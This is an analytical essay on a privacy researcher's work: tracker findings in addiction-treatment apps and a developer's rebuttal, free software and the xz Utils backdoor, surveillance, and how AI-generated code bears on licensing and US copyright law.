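Other companies' code often seemed to have more access than its job required. In the Kaden Health app, code from the payment company Stripe could read almost everything in the table. It is hard to see why taking a payment for addiction treatment should require a list of the patient's other apps, though payment companies do use some details of a phone to detect fraud. PursueCare had the best results. The researchers found none of these identifiers going to other companies' code, and Exodus detected no trackers.

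A call graph shows what code can do, and ExpressVPN acknowledged that it could not prove what any company did with the data. According to the report, seven apps accessed the advertising ID, but its table names a recipient for only three of them. Google is a named recipient for two, yet MedCity News' *Addiction treatment apps pose privacy risks* reported that all seven made the ID available to Google.

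US law protects addiction records more strictly than most health data. HIPAA, the general health-privacy law, covers certain healthcare organisations and their contractors, and the regulation 42 CFR Part 2 adds protection for records from certain addiction programmes. Jacqueline Seitz, a lawyer at the Legal Action Center, told MedCity News that an advertising ID would count as protected information under both. She said it was difficult to work out whether the laws applied to a given app.

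### DynamiCare's reply

The most detailed rebuttal came from Eric Gastfriend, chief executive of DynamiCare Health, whose app was one of the ten. He made five objections in *Misleading & Inaccurate Claims in TechCrunch Article and ExpressVPN Report*.

Gastfriend objected that the researchers insinuated wrongdoing. He quoted a line about a possible breach of 42 CFR Part 2, for which he saw no grounds. The line came from the news site TechCrunch, but ExpressVPN also wrote that the services "may not" protect patients in accordance with the law. Seitz's comments make that a reasonable worry about apps that give identifiers to advertising companies, but it is much less reasonable for DynamiCare, which had none of the nine trackers that ExpressVPN listed by name. ExpressVPN's report would have been fairer if it had distinguished between the apps on this point.

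Gastfriend also complained of missing context, and he was largely right. DynamiCare rewards patients for attending appointments, so it checks their location during the appointment, and it uses Bluetooth to connect to a breathalyser. ExpressVPN accepted that telehealth apps need a camera but made no similar allowance for Bluetooth or location. Its table lists DynamiCare as the only recipient of the app's location data. Gastfriend added, correctly, that sharing patient data is acceptable under a suitable confidentiality contract, and O'Brien could not see the companies' contracts. But Gastfriend did not say whether the other developers had such contracts with Facebook or AppsFlyer.

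He also objected that some findings were meaningless, because he saw no reason an addiction clinic shouldn't know a patient's phone number. That doesn't address ExpressVPN's concern, which was about other companies' code reading the number, and ExpressVPN named those companies. DynamiCare was not among the five apps in question.

Gastfriend also rejected the suggestion that apps are less confidential than clinics, arguing that app patients can't be spotted in a waiting room. That is a real advantage, but it protects patients from neighbours and acquaintances, and the study was about data companies. He offered no evidence for his broader claim that apps generally protect confidentiality better.

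The most serious objection to the study is that the researchers didn't ask the companies for comment. A single email could have cleared up the questions about location and Bluetooth. Asking would probably have strengthened the study too, because Bicycle Health told MedCity News, when asked, that it was reviewing its use of Branch's SDK over possible problems with advertising identifiers.

Gastfriend wrote that DynamiCare did not itself use the advertising ID, but he confirmed that two Google SDKs in his app did and gave no way to opt out. He saw no harm in this because Google already knows the ID. Without the SDKs, though, Google might not learn when the phone's owner is using an addiction app, although it would already know about the download from its own store. His statement that DynamiCare sends no user information to third parties is hard to reconcile with the two SDKs.

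### When a VPN company pays for the research

Gastfriend accused ExpressVPN of using the study to promote its VPN. PursueCare's chief executive, Nicholas Mercadante, made a similar complaint to mHealthIntelligence, a trade news site, even though his app had come out best.

They had a point about the incentive, since a company that sells privacy products gains when people worry about privacy. ExpressVPN's follow-up article, *Experts respond to our study into telehealth privacy risks*, ends with an advertisement for its VPN. The experts it presents include Stoltman, a partner in the study, and it quotes none of the developers who objected. O'Brien also had an interest, as he was running PrivacySafe at the time.

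A VPN can't prevent most of the data collection O'Brien reported. It can hide an IP address, but it can't stop an app from reading the phone's advertising ID, phone number or GPS location.

ExpressVPN also published the full list of apps and the tracker signatures for Xoth, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. For the opioid study, ExpressVPN (2021) added the version of each app, a checksum to confirm that a researcher has the same file, and the call graphs. The Defensive Lab Agency released the software that drew the graphs. Anyone who doubted that O'Brien had found a tracker in an app could download the same version and check, and ExpressVPN invited people to do so.

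Open data guards well against false findings but only weakly against slanted presentation. A call graph, for example, would not show that DynamiCare needed Bluetooth for a breathalyser. The facts in these studies therefore deserve more trust than their tone, especially since Gastfriend, who knew his own app and had good reason to look for mistakes, did not identify a false technical finding about it.

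Later research without a VPN company behind it had similar findings. The Opioid Policy Institute and the Legal Action Center examined the websites of 12 online addiction services, and IAPP's *Online substance abuse treatment leaves patients vulnerable to privacy violations* reports that all 12 contained technology that shared user information with third parties. Wired covered the results in November 2022, and Stoltman (2024) published an updated version in *Websites for Opioid Addiction Treatment and Recovery Services*. The institute and the center had both helped with O'Brien's study, so their research is not a fully independent check on it, and they tested websites rather than apps.

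## What does he argue about free software, surveillance and AI?

O'Brien's central claim, which he made in his 2019 talk at LibrePlanet, is that free software is necessary for privacy and security but does not guarantee them. His 2025 warnings about AI also concern the supply of code that outsiders can read and repair.

O'Brien's argument for free software starts from readable source code, which he compares to a scientific result that other people must be able to examine. If experts can read a program, they can check that it has the security features its makers promise, and the makers will find it very hard to hide malicious features. More readers also find more bugs, and fixes spread quickly because the licence leaves few legal obstacles.

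But most people run a compiled version of a program, which somebody could have built from different source code. O'Brien therefore wants reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. A researcher can then compile the public code and compare the result with the version people download.

### The xz Utils backdoor

An attack in 2024 tested all of these steps. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and gradually won the trust of its volunteer maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a back door. On some systems, the back door would have let whoever held a secret key take control remotely through SSH.

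Readable source code did not prevent this. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged archives that Linux distributors download, so reading every line in the public repository would not have revealed the script. Reproducible builds would not have helped either if everyone built from the same compromised archive.

An outsider found the back door by chance. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. Distributors withdrew the bad versions within days, before most stable systems had installed them.

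Open code made Freund's search easier and the repair fast, but the discovery was mostly luck. That fits the first half of O'Brien's claim, that free software is no guarantee.

The word "prerequisite" is harder to defend, because a closed program can be secure and outsiders can learn a good deal about one without its source. O'Brien's own tracker research did this with a scanner that read the names left in finished apps. Without the source, though, outsiders can't check a program thoroughly or repair it themselves. In 2020, attackers planted a back door in Orion, a closed network-management product from SolarWinds, and it went undetected for about nine months. Two cases are weak evidence about which kind of software is safer, but SolarWinds' customers had no source to inspect. The claim is sound if it means people need free software to verify privacy and security, but too strong if it means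 nobody can have them otherwise.

### Surveillance and anonymity

In his January 2020 interview with ExpressVPN, O'Brien said his biggest worry for the next few years was snooping by intelligence agencies, which he expected to work closely with private companies. As evidence, he cited Snowden's disclosures and Vault 7, a collection of documents on CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017. He thought Amazon, Google and Facebook had put surveillance software into almost all communication between people and were now moving it into the home through speakers and doorbells. He found this, together with facial recognition and cameras everywhere, "very scary".

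Later evidence supports him on the link between companies and governments. In *Online Behavioral Ads Fuel the Surveillance Industry*, Cohen (2025) describes how real-time bidding, the automated auction that decides which ad a person sees, sends details about that person to thousands of potential bidders, including data brokers. Some of the data ends up with governments, and an agency that can buy location records may not need to hack a phone or seek a judge's approval.

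O'Brien was less accurate about the business side. He told ExpressVPN that he did not believe in the power of the advertising-funded internet and that it stood on shaky ground. But Alphabet's annual reports show that Google's advertising revenue rose from about $135 billion in 2019 to about $265 billion in 2024. He better explained why such companies collect so much data, saying that app prices had fallen so low that developers could hardly live on sales and that investors often valued a start-up's data above the business itself. He recommended free software from F-Droid and social networks such as Mastodon, but this leaves open who would pay for the services that advertising now funds.

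He also defended anonymity itself. He said it had become "a dirty word" in the US, the UK and Europe, and saw this as a symptom of a "totalitarian shift" that could end in control over people's most private thoughts. His remedies were VPNs, Tor and newer networks, including the protocols his own PrivacySafe devices used. "Totalitarian" is a strong word for countries where Tor and VPNs remained legal, and he gave no evidence that the shift would go that far.

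O'Brien was wrong when he said in the interview that strong encryption was illegal in Australia. He was probably thinking of the Assistance and Access Act of 2018, which lets Australian police and intelligence agencies order a communications company to help them reach data, and lets the attorney-general order it to build a new means of doing so. But the act does not ban strong encryption. Section 317ZG, which it added to the Telecommunications Act, forbids any order that would make a company build in a "systemic weakness", including a new ability to decrypt. Critics have good reason to worry about how narrowly the act defines that phrase, because a weakness aimed at one person's device may not qualify.

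More recently, O'Brien has applied the same concerns to particular products. In October 2025, Google switched off remote control for its oldest Nest thermostats. According to Android Authority's *Google pulled the plug on old Nest thermostats* (2025), the security researcher Cody Kociemba was trying to revive them when he discovered they were still sending data to Google. In a comment that Yale Privacy Lab posted, O'Brien said that proximity signals alone can show when people are home, out or asleep, and that "a very clear picture of household routine" builds up over time. Google confirms on its support page that Nest thermostats use sensors to detect activity in the home, so his inference is technically reasonable. But he was describing what the data could reveal, and Kociemba's discovery does not show that Google was using it this way.

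The lab also opposes online face checks, in which a website scans a visitor's face to confirm their identity or estimate their age. In April 2025 it called face verification "a serious threat" to privacy and urged its followers to support the activist group Fight for the Future's campaign against online ID checks. The objection follows from O'Brien's defence of anonymity, since a visitor who must show a face or passport is no longer anonymous to whoever checks it.

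Lawmakers have mostly taken the opposite position. Barnett (2026), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, reports that about half the US states have age-verification laws and that EU countries are preparing an age-verification app. Barnett is not convinced that zero-knowledge proofs of age will solve the privacy problem, as some supporters hope. Such a proof can hide a birth date from the website, but someone still has to check the person's age before issuing the credential.

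### "License amnesia"

O'Brien's best-known argument about AI appeared in October 2025 in ZDNET's *Why open source may not survive the rise of generative AI* (Gewirtz, 2025). Slashdot's *Does Generative AI Threaten the Open Source Ecosystem?* reproduces the main passages. AI companies train their models on thousands of free-software projects, turning the code into billions of numerical weights with no usable record of where any of it came from. The model can then produce a fragment of somebody's code without its author, licence or context, which O'Brien calls "license amnesia".

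Suppose a programmer named Maria publishes a 60-line function that repairs badly formatted dates. She releases it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), with her name and a licence notice at the top. A developer at a software company later asks an AI assistant for a function to do the same job, and the assistant produces Maria's code almost word for word, without the notice. The developer pastes it into a closed-source commercial program.

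If the company sells that program, the GPL requires it to keep Maria's notice, offer customers the source code and license the combined program under the GPL. The company does none of this because nobody there knows Maria exists. A few months later, the developer finds that the function mishandles leap years and fixes the company's copy. The bug remains in Maria's version and in every other program that uses her version. In O'Brien's words, developers "can't give back because they don't know where to send their contributions".

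He fears that this will turn free software into a resource that companies mine and nobody replenishes. Projects that lose contributors also lose the people who patch security holes, and much of the world's software depends on those projects. This concern is connected to the 2019 argument that quick patches are a main reason to trust free software.

If the assistant instead writes a different function that does the same job, the company would owe Maria nothing and would not have to follow her licence. Copyright covers the way a programmer expresses an idea in code, but not the idea of repairing dates. The legal part of O'Brien's argument therefore depends on how often models copy closely. The other part does not depend on copying, because in both cases the company gets its function without ever coming across Maria's project.

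AI models can copy code from their training data. O'Brien told ZDNET in 2023 that ChatGPT had already repeated GPL code verbatim, Gewirtz reports in *If ChatGPT produces AI-generated code for your app*. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post by mjbommar on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes an extreme demonstration. The author trained a small model to memorise and output the source code of a 1994 version of the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL, then released the model under the permissive MIT licence, which has no copyleft condition. Because mjbommar built the model to memorise code, it shows that a model's weights can contain copyleft code, but not how often commercial assistants output such code.

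Many Slashdot commenters were unpersuaded. Some said short snippets are usually too generic to be copyrighted, which is often true of a few lines but less likely to be true of Maria's 60 lines. One mentioned scanners that companies already use to reject code too similar to public projects. Such scanners weaken O'Brien's claim that there is no feasible way to trace a fragment, at least for near-exact copies.

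The strongest objection was that people who paste in snippets never gave much back anyway. They used to copy from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, without contributing to anything. People who run a whole free program and hit a bug still have a reason to send in a fix. The GPL has never required anyone to send improvements to the original author, so much of what O'Brien calls reciprocity is custom, which can continue when programmers adopt a new tool.

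AI may even help some projects. In an OSGeo forum thread about the ZDNET article *Why open source may not survive the rise of generative AI*, the maintainer of an open-source mapping project said AI was quite beneficial because it made it possible to do work that once needed a large engineering department.

Another Slashdot reader argued that AI wrote only pieces of code too small for licences to matter. But in early 2026 Dan Blanchard, the maintainer of a Python library called chardet, released a complete rewrite made with the AI tool Claude Code. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* explains that the library had been under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL, and that Blanchard put the new version under the MIT licence. He said he started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. Commenters replied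 that Claude had probably seen the old chardet in training, so the instruction could not guarantee that the new code was independent.

In this case, Blanchard knew which licence applied to the old code and wanted a different one. Weinberg (2026) sees the dispute as a possible sign of how fragile open source's legal model has become. If anyone can have a copyleft program rewritten in a few days, that may threaten copyleft more than stray fragments do.

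Like O'Brien, Clark Asay expects the commons to shrink. In *Artificial Code* (2026), he argues that much AI-written code has no copyright, so free-software licences, which rest on copyright, can't govern it. He expects companies to protect their software with secrecy and patents instead, which would leave less code public. This would also hurt AI developers, because their models need new human-written code to keep improving. Asay emphasises new code that never had a valid licence, whereas O'Brien emphasises old code that loses its licence.

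Researchers at Yale's Digital Ethics Center propose a licence that would extend copyleft to AI models. It may have little force where the law lets companies train models without permission, because they would not need to accept its conditions. The technology writer Molly White doubts that any licence can prohibit every unwelcome use while keeping the benefits of free access.

A more modest proposal is to keep records. The Free Software Foundation Europe's August 2026 analysis, *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, repeats advice that contributors should disclose which AI system and version they used and how it helped. Maria's fellow maintainers would then know which code to check, though not where it came from.

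### The "four-part doctrine"

In the same month as the ZDNET article on open source, O'Brien also talked to ZDNET about Sora 2, OpenAI's tool for making lifelike videos from written prompts. He said that a "four-part doctrine" had taken shape in US law:

- Only works that humans create can have copyright.
- AI output generally has no copyright and is in the public domain by default.
- The person or organisation using the AI is responsible if the output infringes someone's copyright.
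- Nobody may train an AI on copyrighted material without permission.

The rules about authorship are much better supported than those about liability and training. The leading case on human authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a computer scientist tried to register an image that he said an algorithm had created autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023 (Bilzin Sumberg, 2026). An appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Guan (2026), in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, treats the requirement of a human author as settled.

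The public-domain rule is right for raw AI output. Bilzin Sumberg says prompting alone does not earn copyright protection, and Elmahjub (2025) defends the public domain as the proper default on philosophical grounds. But most real work mixes human and machine contributions. According to NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, the Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that human expression remains protected even in a work that includes AI material. Guan complains that people who guide, edit or select what an AI produces still have no workable test.

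O'Brien knew about this middle ground in 2023, when he pointed Gewirtz to the Copyright Office's decision on a graphic novel with images from the AI generator Midjourney. The book as a whole had copyright because a human had written the text and arranged the pages, but the individual images had none. The FSFE applies the same reasoning to software. A developer who designs a program's structure and fits AI-written pieces into it can probably claim copyright in the whole and release it under the GPL. A developer who asks an AI for a complete program probably can't claim copyright, and without it has nothing to license. Blanchard's MIT licence for chardet could fail for this reason if too little of the design was his.

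"Public domain" can also mislead. If an assistant reproduces Maria's function, the company gains no copyright in it, but Maria keeps hers.

The FSFE agrees with O'Brien that liability for copied output generally falls on the user who distributes it, and adds that not knowing about the copying is no defence. O'Brien's rule is good advice for anyone using these tools, but it leaves out the companies that make them, which can also be sued. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" with Sora 2. Authors and publishers have also sued the company.

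His rule on training goes further than the courts have. Whether training on copyrighted work is legal usually depends on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025, four months before O'Brien spoke to ZDNET, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use. One found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta on the evidence before the court but warned that such training would often be illegal.

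Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion or more, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025). That sum is a strong reason to obtain books lawfully, but a settlement sets no precedent, and this one did not concern training on lawful copies.

The best support for O'Brien's rule is a case about a legal search tool. In February 2025 a federal district court in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing tool. The judge noted that the case involved only non-generative AI. In September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court also ruled that the use was not fair, and it too distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The case therefore doesn't settle the question for chatbots or video generators.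 As of late 2026, training without permission is unlawful in some circumstances and lawful in others.

O'Brien was more careful in 2023, when he told Gewirtz there had been "no conclusive decisions" on the fair-use defence. Oddly, he sounded more certain in October 2025, after the two California rulings on generative AI had mostly gone against his view. Free-software authors may also find it harder than novelists to defeat that defence, since they often have no sales to lose.

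### The copyright trolls that haven't arrived

In 2023 O'Brien also predicted that there would "soon" be "an entire sub-industry of trolling that mirrors patent trolls" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023, *Open source isn't ready for generative AI*). Patent trolls are firms that make their money by demanding payment for alleged infringement. O'Brien thought that as more developers used AI to write proprietary code, closed code would spread into other people's programs, and firms would send out demands to stop using it.

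There is little sign of it three years later. Asay wrote in January 2026 that software had largely stayed out of the copyright fights over AI, and credited free software, which gave AI companies plenty of low-risk material to train on.

The main exception is *Doe v. GitHub*, in which programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot in 2022, before O'Brien's prediction. It is a different kind of case because the plaintiffs are programmers who say the companies misused their code, not firms seeking payments from Copilot's users. According to the Communications of the ACM, one of their main claims is that the companies ignored licences that require credit to the original developers. MBHB's *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI-Generated Code* reports that the district court dismissed most of the claims and that the case went to the Ninth Circuit on appeal.

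The comparison with patents was always weak, since a patent owner can win against someone who invented the same thing independently, while a copyright owner has to prove copying. O'Brien's own rule about the public domain creates another difficulty, because a firm can't enforce copyright in code that an AI wrote on its own. A troll would need rights in human-written code and evidence that an AI assistant had reproduced it. Firms may be sending demand letters, which rarely become public, but nothing so far amounts to the industry he predicted.
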